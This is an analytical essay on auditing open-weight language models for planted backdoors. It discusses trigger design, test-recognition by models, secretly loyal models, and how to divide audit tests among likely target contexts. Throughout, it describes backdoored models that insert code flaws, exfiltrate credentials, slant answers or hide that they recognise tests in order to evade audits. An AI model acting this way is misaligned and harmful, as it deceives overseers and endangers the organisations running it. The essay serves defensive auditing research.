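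This leaves future details that the saboteur knows about and the auditor does not. A spy may have seen the victim's plans, but the victim can add its planned names to the tests. The saboteur's government may also control the detail. For example, it could choose the name of a software library now, have a company publish the library two years later, and wait for the victim to install it. This supplied trigger would arrive as part of ordinary work, and no replay of older files would contain it. The victim can partly address this by repeating the replay with recent tasks after adopting the model, but some sabotaged code may already be in use by then.

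Secrecy can also prevent an outside auditor from testing the model on real files, such as a defence contractor's classified documents or a hospital's patient records. Because the weights are downloadable, either organisation can run the replay on its own isolated computers, using the auditor's tools, and report only the results. This requires people who are allowed to see the files and able to judge the model's answers. If offices may not see each other's files, each office needs such people, and the details specific to any office without them will go untested.

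## Can a backdoor fire freely in use by recognising tests?

A saboteur might try to escape replay by using a trigger that distinguishes real use from testing, regardless of who the victim is. Such a backdoor would fire on almost every input after deployment and on none before it. In the earlier notation, q_u would be near one and q_t near zero, so stealth would no longer limit reach. The saboteur would need neither millions of uses nor any knowledge of the victim.

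However, a model learns about its situation only from its input. If a test supplies exactly the input that a real task would, the backdoor is as likely to fire in one as in the other. It can fire freely and stay hidden only if tests look different from real work, and a short argument shows how different they must look. Take one real input and one test input, and guess that the real one is whichever sets off the backdoor. If both do, or neither does, toss a coin. This guess is right with probability ½(1 + q_u − q_t). It can't beat the best possible detector, so if that detector picks the real input from such pairs with accuracy A, then

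$$
q_t \ge q_u - (2A - 1)
$$

When A is 62%, a backdoor that fires on every real input must also fire on at least 76% of tests. Even when A is 99%, it must fire on at least 2% of them, or 2,000 times in 100,000 tests.

### Dates and later events

A date can separate testing from use because testing usually comes first. The sleeper agents' trigger was a year, and *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price, Panickssery and colleagues, 2024) used news headlines from after the model's training data ended. A headline can work as a trigger even when the input doesn't include the date.

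In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested a date trigger in agents built from two small open-weight models. When the system prompt gave the year as 2026, the agents sent the user's credentials to an outsider while doing the requested work on at least 99.6% of 1,000 requests, compared with at most 0.6% of the same requests when the prompt gave an earlier year. Across 18 benchmarks, the backdoored versions of the larger model had average scores within 0.6 percentage points of the original's.

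A misfire rate of 0.6% would still produce 600 false activations in 100,000 tests, and a stolen credential is easy to recognise. One version did not misfire in 1,000 requests, but by the rule of three its true misfire rate could be as high as 0.3%.

The simplest test for an auditor is to set the date forward, which anyone running an open-weight model can do. Trying every day of the next ten years takes about 3,650 tests if the date is the only condition and a single firing is recognisable. Detecting insecure code takes repeated tests, so running 100 tasks for each date would bring the total to about 365,000.

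But a model may not fully accept the new date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) compares the year models state when asked with the year implied by whether they continue "In 2030 there" with a past or a future verb. When the year in the system prompt was changed, a small model trained to read the year from that prompt stated the new year correctly for 94.6% of 351 target years, but its verbs matched the new year for only 1.7%. Among nine other recent models, Qwen3.5-27B's verbs matched most often, at 53.3% of target years, although it stated the right year every time.

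This matters less for an audit than it may seem to. The sense of time behind the verbs comes from training, and a downloaded model's weights don't change, so it will be just as out of date in real use in 2030 as in a test that pretends to be in 2030. The rest of the input can give the test away, such as file timestamps, software versions and news that all stop in 2026, so a careful auditor has to change those too.

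An auditor can often test for headline triggers with real headlines. Developers usually release a model months after its training data ends, so a backdoor that responds to any later news would fire for a tester who pasted in this week's headlines. The saboteur could instead make the backdoor respond only to events further in the future, which the auditor would have to invent. Nobody seems to have measured how reliably invented news would set off such a backdoor, and a model might treat it as fiction.

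Waiting also leaves the saboteur with fewer victims, since many may have moved to a newer model by the chosen date. Researchers who test the old model after that date will trigger the backdoor whenever they supply the true date.

### Markers that test laboratories lack

The company name in Banerjee and Aarne's two-condition trigger identifies a single victim. A saboteur who wanted to reach every customer would need a broader trigger, such as the general messiness of a working codebase or the absence of obvious test features.

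Many tests have obvious features. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, its reasoning relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. But laboratories can change these features after a model's release, and if a customer tests the model by replaying its own past tasks, those tasks already contain the markers that identify the customer. This kind of trigger therefore works mainly against outside auditors who write their own tests.

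### How well models recognise tests

The third possibility is to make the backdoor depend on the model's own judgement of whether it is being tested. Researchers call the ability to make this judgement evaluation awareness. Hughes and colleagues warn that research on poisoned models mostly assumes a specific trigger phrase and has not kept up with the rapid improvement in models' awareness of their situation.

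The first systematic benchmark of whether models can tell tests from real use, by Needham and colleagues in 2025, contained 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score on that benchmark was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' work. The score, called AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing. For their own benchmark, Li and colleagues showed 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones to 12 models, asking up to five yes-or-no questions chosen to suit each model. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with the four open-weight models between 0.78 and 0.81.

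With A at 0.89, the inequality above means that a backdoor that fired on every real input would also fire on at least 22% of those tests. But these models were answering a question about a finished transcript, without special training. A saboteur could train a model to recognise tests, and might do better.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, did train a model to act on its judgement of whether it was being tested. They taught Qwen3.5-27B to add a harmless symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention tests in its written reasoning. The table compares their results with those of Williams and colleagues. The last column shows how often a backdoor would fire if it fired on everything the model did not judge to be a test.

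| Inputs | Judging model | Taken for tests | Backdoor would fire on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six groups of conventional tests | GPT-5.2 | 98.9–100% | 0–1.1% |
| Real ChatGPT conversations | GPT-5.2 | 5.4% | 94.6% |
| Replayed ChatGPT conversations | GPT-5.2 | 5.1% | 94.9% |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Trained Qwen | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| HarmBench, a set of harmful requests | Trained Qwen | 5.0% | 95.0% |
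| Two safety tests for agents | Trained Qwen | 0–0.2% | 99.8–100% |
| WildChat conversations | Trained Qwen | 14.8% | 85.2% |

GPT-5.2 can distinguish conventional tests from real use almost as well as a saboteur would want. The Qwen model recognised few tests other than exam questions, so a backdoor that relied on its judgement would have fired in nearly every agent test. It also classified about one in seven real chats as tests, although some WildChat users may have been testing the model.

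A backdoor designed to stay silent during tests will also fail to fire when the model mistakes real use for a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models that were told in the system prompt that they were deployed still answered that they were in an evaluation 15% to 55% of the time. Text in the style of AI researchers raised this rate by 13 to 27 percentage points, so such a backdoor might not fire for customers who write that way.

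An auditor can't rely on a model to reveal when it suspects a test. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6, when asked afterwards, identified 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without prompting in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Examining the model's internal activity is not yet a dependable alternative. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple detectors could use this activity to separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, with AUROC above 0.7. But when Donnelly and colleagues tried three families of such methods on their Qwen model, none reliably predicted when the symbol would appear.

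### Tests made from real work

GPT-5.2 judged replayed conversations and real ones to be tests at about the same rate. A backdoor that fired unless the model judged a conversation to be a test would fire on about 95% of both, and the first few replays would probably expose it if the payload was easy to recognise.

Realistic tests are harder to make for agents, because each step depends on what the agent's tools return. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) summarised tasks from logs of their institute's use of a coding agent, then had another model simulate the user and the tools. Most of the models they tested did no better than chance at telling these simulations from the original sessions, and the best was right in 62% of pairs. Models still recognised the institute's main tests, in which they had opportunities to sabotage safety research.

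Those scenarios are suspicious partly because of the tasks they contain. An auditor looking for a freely firing backdoor doesn't need them, since ordinary tasks should set it off. Replayed logs can miss rare, severe risks, and OpenAI considers traditional tests better for those, but a backdoor that fires on most real inputs is not rare.

Outside auditors can also start from public logs. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had an AI auditor continue each one in three ways with each of three models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. In the 900 audits, the models never said outright that they were being tested, and they expressed some suspicion in five. When a judge model compared the audits with other real sessions, it picked the audit as more realistic 42% of the time. In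 the same comparison, it picked the sessions the audits came from 43% of the time and scenarios written from scratch 29% of the time.

Small mistakes can still reveal that a session is a test. Kimi K3's output described an invented file identifier as looking like a "fake mocked value". A hostile developer could also train the model to recognise sessions taken from public logs, which testers can avoid by using a customer's private logs.

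Old logs may also contain another model's writing. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a real transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in how test-like it seemed, and the effect persisted after they replaced the last nine messages. A backdoor could in principle treat unfamiliar earlier answers as a sign of a replay, but it would then also fail to fire for real users who switched models partway through a task.

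The most direct way to test for such a backdoor is to run the model on live work alongside the tool already in use, and examine its outputs without using them. When a programmer asks for one function, the suspect model receives the same request it would receive after adoption, so it cannot distinguish the test from real use. This method fails for longer tasks, because the agent's next input depends on what its last action did. Williams and colleagues point out that letting an untested model act on live systems risks causing the harm that the test is meant to predict.

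The agent therefore needs a copy of the codebase and simulated replies from everything else. Williams and colleagues tried this on coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. They asked a judge model to pick the real ending from pairs of one real and one simulated ending, where a 50% error rate would mean it could not tell them apart. At first, the judge chose the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% once the simulator had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. An outside auditor will rarely have all of these, but a customer testing a model on its own work might.

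### Firing only when the model is sure

Instead of letting the backdoor fire freely, the saboteur could restrict it to the inputs that look least like tests. Suppose the model gives every input a realism score, the scores for tests and real inputs follow bell curves of equal width, and A is 0.80, about what Li and colleagues measured for open-weight models. To have a 95% chance of not firing on any of 100,000 tests, the backdoor can fire on only about one real input in 9,000. A victim who makes a million queries would still set it off about 110 times.

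A trigger unrelated to testing left no safe range in that case. The saboteur needed a trigger about six times as common in use as in tests, and this one is about 200 times as common. Even with A at 0.62, the same calculation gives about four firings in a million uses, just enough for a safe range. Nobody has measured whether real scores behave this way so far out in the tail, and 746 transcripts are too few to establish it. But making tests hard to recognise may not be enough against a patient saboteur, though tests whose inputs exactly match real ones would remove the advantage completely.

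### Noticing the backdoor after deployment

A backdoor that fires on most of a victim's inputs gives the victim many chances to notice it. Even if the victim has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of noticing each firing, independently of the others, a backdoor that fires 950,000 times in a million uses has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping notice.

Conspicuous payloads are especially vulnerable. The agents in Pallakonda and colleagues' experiment never mentioned the theft in their replies under standard settings, but they still had to issue a command to carry it out. A monitor that inspected each command before it ran caught every theft and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. All the thefts used the same command, so this result doesn't show how well the monitor would catch thefts that used other commands.

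A subtle payload makes each firing much harder to notice, and repeated firings may not give independent chances of detection, since a reviewer who misses one kind of flaw will probably keep missing it. But a saboteur who wants to stay within the normal error rate of AI-written code, as Banerjee and Aarne's operatives do, must limit how often the backdoor fires. If a clean model writes flaws in 10% of answers and the backdoor adds one whenever it fires, firing on nearly every input would make nearly every answer flawed. To keep the total to 12%, the backdoor could add a flaw to only about one in 45 of the answers that would otherwise be sound.

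At 12%, reviewers would need to check about 3,800 answers each from the suspect model and a clean one to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With an open-weight model, the evidence is scattered across customers who each see only their own logs. Detection after deployment may also come too late if the saboteur needed only one vulnerability in one important system.

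### What remains of the constraint

A backdoor that fires whenever it does not recognise a test avoids the risk of missing the victim, but it may fire during a realistic test. This risk is small with conventional benchmarks, which current models recognise almost every time, but it can be much larger with tests made from real work. If the backdoor mistakes just 1% of realistic tests for real use, 300 such tests have a 95% chance of setting it off. Reaching the same chance with a trigger that occurs three times in a million inputs would take about a million tests.

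The constraint therefore fully applies only where testers can reproduce the victim's inputs, which is easiest for single requests and hardest for long tasks that depend on live systems. Elsewhere, the saboteur can gain some stealth by making the backdoor fire rarely, and more by making each firing hard to recognise.

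## How do the saboteur's aims narrow the triggers worth testing?

An auditor who can't obtain the victim's files has to invent realistic tests, but there are far more realistic tasks than anyone can test. The lift calculation assumed the auditor had a reason to concentrate on one context. The saboteur's aims can provide that reason, because a backdoor is worth planting only if it fires where the payload helps the saboteur.

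If the suspected saboteur is a developer working for a rival state, the auditor can reason from the aim to the trigger in six steps:

1. The principal is the state, and it wants a way into the systems of American defence contractors.
2. The victims are contractors that run the downloaded model, along with the suppliers whose code they use.
3. The model can affect those systems through the code it writes. It has no such opportunity when an employee asks it to translate a menu.
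4. The payload is a flaw that the state can exploit later and that a reviewer would take for an ordinary mistake.
5. One usable flaw in an important system may be enough, so the backdoor can afford to miss many of its chances. It can't afford to fire so often that reviewers notice.
6. The trigger is therefore something that often accompanies security-relevant code at contractors and is much rarer elsewhere, such as a contractor's name in a copyright notice.

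Each step removes inputs that the auditor would otherwise have to test. Suppose, as before, that contractors send one query in a thousand, and a fifth of those ask for code in which a flaw could let an outsider in. Tests containing only such requests have a lift of 5,000 for that context. In the example of a model serving a billion queries, about 3,400 of these tests would close the saboteur's safe range, compared with 17 million ordinary ones. This assumes that the tests contain the trigger as often as the real requests do, and that the auditor recognises every firing.

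However, any of the steps may be wrong. An auditor who is 80% sure of each of the six, independently of the others, will be right about all of them only 26% of the time, so it is safer to work from several possible aims than from one.

The auditor's guess at the trigger doesn't have to be exact. In the experiments by Hughes and colleagues, a backdoor trained on names for Joe Biden also responded to other American presidents. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that, for several methods of planting backdoors, words other than the planted trigger also brought out harmful answers. Some of those words may have worked as jailbreaks rather than by setting off the backdoor, and other backdoors, such as the one in Lelle's classifier, are more selective. An auditor who suspects that contractors are the target should therefore try many contractors'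 names.

### Four aims and their triggers

The same reasoning leads to different tests for different aims.

| Aim | Likely natural triggers | Likely supplied triggers | Payload to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak code at defence contractors | Names of contractors and weapons programmes, federal naming styles, copyright notices | A string that an insider adds to the code, or a comment in a public library | Exploitable flaws in working code, more often than for other customers |
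| Theft of data through an agent's tools | Confidential files, a particular tool or permission, an organisation's name | An email, support ticket or web page that the agent reads | An action that sends data somewhere the task does not require |
| Slanted answers on a state's political interests | The topics themselves, such as the state's leaders, territorial claims and critics | Almost none, because the public would have to type them | Omissions, one-sided framing or false statements that favour the state |
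| Failure during a conflict | The adversary's equipment and markings, local place names, reports of fighting | A new visual marker, or a phrase sent out when fighting starts | Refusals, delays or wrong results that begin only under those conditions |

Most natural triggers in the table belong to classes that Matsuoka lists as demonstrated or plausible. These classes include organisational, geographic and political context, tool names and an agent's set of permissions. Zhang and Pei describe a shift in attack research from odd words, which a reader might notice, to triggers that blend into legitimate text.

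**Weak code.** In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, Chinese intelligence has spent billions on finding flaws one system at a time, and defenders often patch them before anyone can use them. Sabotaging a coding model would be more efficient, because the model would add flaws wherever its customers used it to write software. The bugs in the scenario are subtle, such as timing errors, gaps in login checks and memory-handling mistakes. An auditor should therefore set tasks in which those errors are possible, because a backdoored model asked only to sort a list would have no opportunity to introduce them.

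Matsuoka breaks data theft down into five conditions, all of which must hold: the agent has access to a secret, the trigger appears, the agent has the authority to act, the data has a permitted route out, and somebody can receive it. A test that lacks any of the first four can't reveal the theft, so the auditor has to give the agent a decoy secret, tools that can send it out, and a simulated network that records where it goes. In a sealed test environment, an agent would pass even if it had a backdoor.

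The five conditions also narrow the range of victims. Matsuoka points out that a company hosting a model on its own servers needs no backdoor to keep whatever users submit. The likely targets of this payload are therefore organisations that run the open-weight model themselves and connect it to tools.

If a saboteur wants a model to give slanted answers, that aim almost determines the trigger. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives the example of a model that secretly serves Kim Jong Un. It behaves normally on 99% of queries but nudges conversations about the Korean peninsula, nuclear policy or sanctions towards North Korea's view. An auditor who knew only whom the model serves could list those three topics, and tests confined to them would have a lift of about 100.

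Hughes and colleagues built a backdoor of this kind that made models negative about Elon Musk whenever he was relevant, even in answer to a question about Tesla's factories. In the strongest version at each of six model sizes, 55% to 100% of the answers that discussed him were negative, compared with at most 3% when the trigger was absent. They call this the stealthiest attack in their benchmark, because it can't be found by searching through individual words or by a defender who doesn't already suspect the target. A defender who does suspect Musk has a 96% chance of exposing even the weakest of these backdoors within four questions.

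Banerjee and Aarne likewise regard broad political bias as the least worrying kind of sabotage, because evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking about sensitive topics. They say it is harder to agree on what counts as a neutral answer. A slant could also come from censorship laws or the training data, so finding one doesn't show that anyone planted a backdoor.

A fixed date is a poor trigger for a state that wants a system to fail during a conflict, because the state can rarely know years ahead when a war will start. Signs of the war itself are more useful triggers. Banerjee and Aarne describe a military drone that works normally until it detects a particular marker on the battlefield, then malfunctions or fails to engage its target.

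If the adversary's forces already use the marker, auditors can show it to the drone. If the adversary has designed a new marker and is keeping it secret until the war, auditors can infer from the aim that they should test markings on vehicles, but they cannot infer the design. Tests for this aim are also the hardest to make realistic, because there are no records of a future war to replay.

By the same reasoning, an auditor with a limited budget can give other aims low priority. Banerjee and Aarne leave criminals off their list of main suspects because stealing a model or holding data to ransom pays better for less effort. They also consider an attacker who biases a model in favour of certain shares to profit from the price rise, but such an attacker couldn't predict how far traders would follow the model's advice, and regulators watch for unusual trading.

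### Does the auditor have to know the aim?

In the post introducing their benchmark, Hughes and colleagues argue that without knowing the attack's objective, it is impossible to defend against a good backdoor, meaning one that leaves the model capable and well behaved enough to pass ordinary audits. They give two reasons.

A defender who doesn't know what kind of trigger to look for faces two problems. First, every model is full of harmless conditional behaviour. If a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:", the model answers in Spanish, using internal workings much like a backdoor's. A search for any behaviour that depends on a condition would therefore return mostly false alarms. Second, a good backdoor leaves no trace without its trigger, so the defender has nothing to find.

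This second reason is overstated, because Khilar's method and Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner both let an auditor find traces of a trigger without knowing the payload. But an attacker can evade Khilar's method, and the scanner works best on fixed phrases.

An undirected search does much worse when the trigger is a theme. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. When the model wrote 512 short texts with no prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. This text, a question about the title of the fourth book, was not obsessive enough to set off the payload. A new scoring method ranked it second of the 512, but the first and third texts were meaningless strings of numbers.

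That result supports the first reason. An auditor without a saboteur's aim in mind would have had no reason to follow up the Harry Potter question and ignore the numbers. Even with a perfect list of a model's conditional behaviours, an auditor would need some idea of what harm to expect in order to sort the harmful ones from the harmless.

"Knowing the objective" can mean knowing the payload or knowing the principal and the victim. In the benchmark, the defender knew the payload, such as an end to refusals, and so could score each candidate trigger but had no hint that the trigger was "pls". A defender who knows the principal and the victim also has some idea of what the trigger might be. Lamerton and Roger found that auditors did better once they knew the principal, though they still missed most of the planted loyalties.

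Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) also treats this knowledge as an advantage that a defender may lack. It proposes contests in which one team hides a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it. If the defenders keep losing, the organisers can let them test for the attackers' specific goal, such as loyalty to President Macron, or behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

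### Broad and narrow backdoors

How much a saboteur's aim reveals about the trigger depends on the kind of backdoor. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) uses two dimensions to classify models that secretly advance a principal's interests: breadth of activation and breadth of action. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains that breadth of activation ranges from responding only to a narrow trigger the attacker defines to continuously judging from context when to act. Breadth of action ranges from a single action fixed in advance to any action the model thinks will help the principal.

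An auditor can most easily infer a trigger from the saboteur's aim when the trigger is a feature of the victim's work, which is neither very narrow nor very broad. A random password, at the narrow extreme, has no connection to the aim that would help the auditor infer it. At the broad extreme, the model has no fixed trigger and acts whenever it judges that doing so would serve the principal. The auditor then only needs to create a situation in which the principal would gain, without guessing any specific words.

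But a model with that much judgement can also weigh the risk of exposure. It may let a good opportunity pass because the situation looks like a test, or because a better one is likely to come later. Testers can still use the aim to identify the right situations, but the trigger may fire very rarely when they test them.

The inference from a saboteur's aims to what is worth testing is strong when the payload is fixed, because a grader can look for that one behaviour, but it weakens as the model gains freedom to choose its actions. A model that served a rival state might introduce a flaw into work for a contractor, give an official an overly reassuring summary or leave a warning out of a report, and nobody could list every such action in advance. The grader can still infer from the aim whose interests to check. In that case, it is more useful to compare how the model treats different parties,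 for instance by changing only the named customer, than to search for a particular payload.

The coding backdoor has a fairly narrow trigger (a recognisable kind of customer) and a fairly narrow payload (a flaw). This is close to the best case for using a saboteur's aims to narrow the triggers worth testing.

Kwon and colleagues argue that secret loyalties give defenders a starting point because each one serves a specific principal, whereas a model that goes wrong by accident may do so in any direction. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, mostly senior officials in rival and allied states and the heads of AI companies, and 500 to 2,000 more if every insider with access to the training systems is included. It also predicts that secret loyalties will show up as fairly specific, predictable misbehaviour that realistic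 tests could catch.

That expectation is more plausible for fixed payloads than for actions the model chooses. The count also covers people who might subvert a leading American developer. For a foreign open-weight model, the first principals to consider would be the developer's own government and leadership. Even one principal can require many tests, since a government may want several things from several kinds of victim.

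### A password to use later

A state that doesn't yet know what it will want from a model could plant a password that makes the model obey whatever instructions follow, and decide years later how to use it. Forethought describes a password of this kind, which removes a model's safeguards so that it helps with anything. Forethought considers such a password a lot less worrying than a hidden loyalty, but possibly much harder to defend against.

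Knowing the saboteur's aim mostly doesn't help an auditor find such a password, because the same random phrase could serve a plan to steal data or a plan to weaken code. Matsuoka notes that one party can plant a backdoor, a second can activate it and a third can benefit, so the person who uses the phrase may not even work for the state that planted it.

The auditor can still look for the payload. Whatever the state eventually asks for, the model must put the password holder's instructions above those of the organisation that runs it. The auditor can therefore search through the weights for a single target, such as an agent that obeys an order in a document when its system prompt forbids this. Like the searches for lost refusals, this search would also turn up ordinary jailbreaks.

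Using a general password also leaves more evidence than using a backdoor with a built-in payload. The saboteur has to deliver the instructions along with the password, and unless the instructions are disguised too, the victim can read in its logs what the saboteur wanted. The victim can also watch for the delivery without knowing the password. For example, a contractor worried about its coding agent can monitor the few places where outsiders' text reaches that agent.

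Forethought suggests two defences that don't depend on finding the phrase. Defenders could train several passwords of their own into the model and then train them out, hoping to remove the unknown one too. Or they could train in a master password that overrides all others and keep it in the model's input during use. Both are research proposals. Huang and colleagues tried a similar approach, overwriting one backdoor with another, but often failed to erase the original.

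A general password, like any other password, is no use for slanting answers to the public. The objection is most serious for a few valuable targets that the state can already reach. For those targets, an auditor should put less effort into guessing triggers and more into searching the weights and controlling the model's input.

### Dividing the tests among contexts

Once the auditor has a list of contexts, they must decide how many tests to give each one. Mathematicians solved a version of this problem in the 1960s, in which a searcher looks for an object hidden in one of several boxes and may overlook it even in the right box. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, credits the solution to David Blackwell and, independently, to Black in 1965.

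For the auditor, each box is a context. Let w be the context's prior weight, which is the auditor's probability that the backdoor is there before any testing. Let a be the firing rate, here the chance that one test in that context produces a firing the auditor recognises if the backdoor is there. After n tests without a firing, the next test should go to the context with the largest value of

$$
w \times a \times (1-a)^n
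$$

The last factor is the chance that a backdoor in that context would have stayed silent in the tests so far. The product of all the factors is proportional to the chance that the next test there will expose the backdoor. Each test that finds nothing lowers that context's product, until another context has a higher one.

Suppose the auditor suspects a backdoor that weakens code and gives defence contractors a weight of 0.6, power companies 0.3 and banks 0.1. A test in the right context produces a recognisable firing 5% of the time. Under the rule, the first 14 tests go to contractors and the fifteenth goes to power companies. Banks get their first test only after 57 others have found nothing. If the budget is 120 tests and none finds the backdoor, contractors get 56, power companies 43 and banks 21.

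The table compares this with other ways of using the same 120 tests. The last column shows the results if the auditor ranked the contexts in the wrong order and the true weights are 0.1 for contractors, 0.3 for power companies and 0.6 for banks.

| How the auditor spends 120 tests | Chance of at least one firing | Chance if the ranking is backwards |
|---|---|---|
| 56, 43 and 21, by the rule | 90% | 76% |
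| 40 on each context | 87% | 87% |
| All on contractors | 60% | 10% |
| Generic prompts, with a relevant context once in 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.06% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from testing relevant contexts, not from ranking them. Moving from generic prompts to an even split across the relevant contexts raises the chance of firing the trigger from less than 0.1% to 87%. Ranking the contexts correctly adds only three percentage points to that, while ranking them backwards lowers the chance by 11 points. An auditor who has little confidence in the weights therefore loses very little by ignoring them.

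Ranking matters more when firings are rare compared with the number of tests. If the firing rate were 0.5% instead of 5%, an auditor following the rule would run all 120 tests on contractors and have a 27% chance of success, against 18% for an even split. The auditor would need about 1,200 tests to return to roughly 90%. A subtle payload makes ranking matter more in the same way, because the auditor recognises a smaller share of firings, which directly reduces *a*.

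The 90% figure also depends on the list of contexts being complete. If there is a 20% chance that the backdoor is in a context the auditor never thought of, the figure falls to 72%, and more tests on the same three contexts can't raise it above 80%. Adding a plausible fourth context may then help more than refining the weights of the first three.

Tests also differ in how much time and money they take. Asking a political question takes seconds, while testing an agent may require a simulated company with email and files. The general rule is therefore to divide the product by the time or money one more test would take. *Optimal Pure Strategies for a Discrete Search Game* (2023) states the rule as searching wherever the probability of detection per unit of time is highest. If an agent test takes ten times as long as a chat test, its context has to be ten times as promising to come first.

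A saboteur who expects this kind of audit may try to hide the trigger in a context to which the auditor gives little weight. Lidbetter reviews the version of the search problem in which the hider tries to make the search last as long as possible. The hider's best strategy then gives every box some chance of being used. If the hider never used a certain box, the searcher would have no reason to open it, and the hider would be safe there. An auditor should therefore run at least some tests in every plausible context.

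When the boxes are equally easy to search and cost the same, the clever hider chooses among them at random, and the searcher does best by working through all of them in turn. With k contexts, the average number of tests until the first firing is

$$
\frac{k}{a} - \frac{k-1}{2}
$$

At a firing rate of 5%, this comes to 59 tests for three contexts. If one context were enough to test each principal, 25 principals would need 488 tests and 2,000 would need about 39,000, still fewer than the 100,000 conversations in OpenAI's WildChat study. When some boxes take longer to search than others, the hider chooses each box in proportion to its search time. A saboteur following the same strategy would prefer agents' work to chat answers, because agents' work takes more effort to test.

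The hider in these games cares only about delaying the search, so one box is as good as another. A saboteur also needs the payload to be useful when it fires, and in most contexts it would not be. An auditor can therefore skip contexts where it would be useless, such as requests for cake recipes, but should keep a few tests for every context in which the suspected principal would gain something, however unlikely that context seems.

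## Do audits aimed at likely aims find planted backdoors?

Researchers can measure how much knowing a saboteur's aim helps an auditor by planting a backdoor themselves and then auditing the model with different amounts of inside knowledge. Lamerton and Roger did this with their secretly loyal models. Knowing the aim helped, but much less than one would expect from the calculations for contractors, power companies and banks.

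### A model loyal to one politician

They trained three sizes of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen-2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The principal was a politician (Emmanuel Macron, in Lamerton and Roger's post about an earlier round of the work). If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help the politician, the model would encourage violence or sabotage. With everyone else it would behave like an ordinary assistant.

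The training set contained 60,237 invented conversations of three kinds. In the first, the user was an extremist who supported the target politician, and the model encouraged them. In the other two, the model refused, which was meant to make the backdoor precise. One of these kinds looked similar to the first, but the user had no extreme plan to help that politician. In the other, the user was an extremist who supported someone else.

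Lamerton and Roger then tested the models on new conversations, written by an AI model that hadn't written any of the training data. With the right kind of user and the right politician, the payload appeared in 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of 200 conversations, from the smallest model to the largest. It was absent from at least 97.5% of conversations with the wrong kind of user and at least 99% of those with the wrong politician. The AI judge that classified the conversations agreed with a human reader on 45 of 50. All five of its mistakes were innocent conversations that it counted as loyal, so the true activation rates are probably slightly lower.

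### Five levels of knowledge

The audits used two methods. The first was a set of five fixed ("static") techniques:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty
- forcing its answer to begin with words that suggest a confession
- doing the same inside what looks like a private scratchpad
- giving it plain text to continue, without the usual chat format
- letting it write both sides of a conversation about its loyalty

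Each technique produced 30 answers per model at each level of knowledge. The second method was Petri, an automated auditor from Anthropic that plays a user over several turns. It held 20 conversations per model at each level.

The table gives the results for the three main models.

| What the auditor knew | Static answers that revealed the loyalty | Best result for one static technique on one model | Petri |
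|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 450 | 0% | Never drew out the payload |
| 2. Models can have secret loyalties | 0 of 450 | 0% | Never drew out the payload |
| 3. Also the condition, but not the principal | 0 of 450 | 0% | Never drew out the payload |
| 4. Also the principal, but not the condition | 21 of 450 | 17% | Scores close to those of untrained models |
| 5. Both | 52 of 450 | 33% | Payload in 40%, 50% and 40% of runs |

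Knowing the condition did not help an auditor who didn't know the principal. An auditor who knew that the backdoor responded to extremists still had to guess which politician those extremists should support, because the refusals in training had taught the models to ignore other politicians. Knowing only the principal's name helped a little. The 17% in the table comes from five of 30 direct questions to the 7-billion-parameter model.

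The static results are weaker evidence about focused testing than they seem, because most of those techniques ask the model to describe its loyalty, and a backdoor can fire reliably even if the model's answers never reveal it. Petri at the fifth level came much closer to a focused test, because it was told to play frustrated, anti-establishment supporters of the politician who were willing to take extreme action. At the fourth level, it had to work out what sort of user would trigger the payload, and it rarely succeeded.

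An auditor who reasons from a rival state's aims would probably fall between those two levels. That auditor suspects a particular principal, victim (such as contractors) and payload (such as flawed code), but these are guesses, whereas the fifth level supplied the truth.

### Guesses that are nearly right

Lamerton and Roger also trained a 7-billion-parameter model without any of the refusals. Its backdoor fired in 77% of the conversations that should have triggered it, and in many that should not have. The payload appeared in 39% of conversations with extremists who opposed the politician and 19% of those with extremists who supported someone else, though the second figure is probably nearer 13% after allowing for the judge's errors. Politicians who resembled the principal triggered it most often. One politician triggered it in 9 of 17 conversations, and another in none of 11.

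A nearly right guess would often have worked against that model, but it would almost always have failed against the three main models. Some backdoors respond to near misses, as Hughes and colleagues' Biden backdoor did, but a developer can train the model not to.

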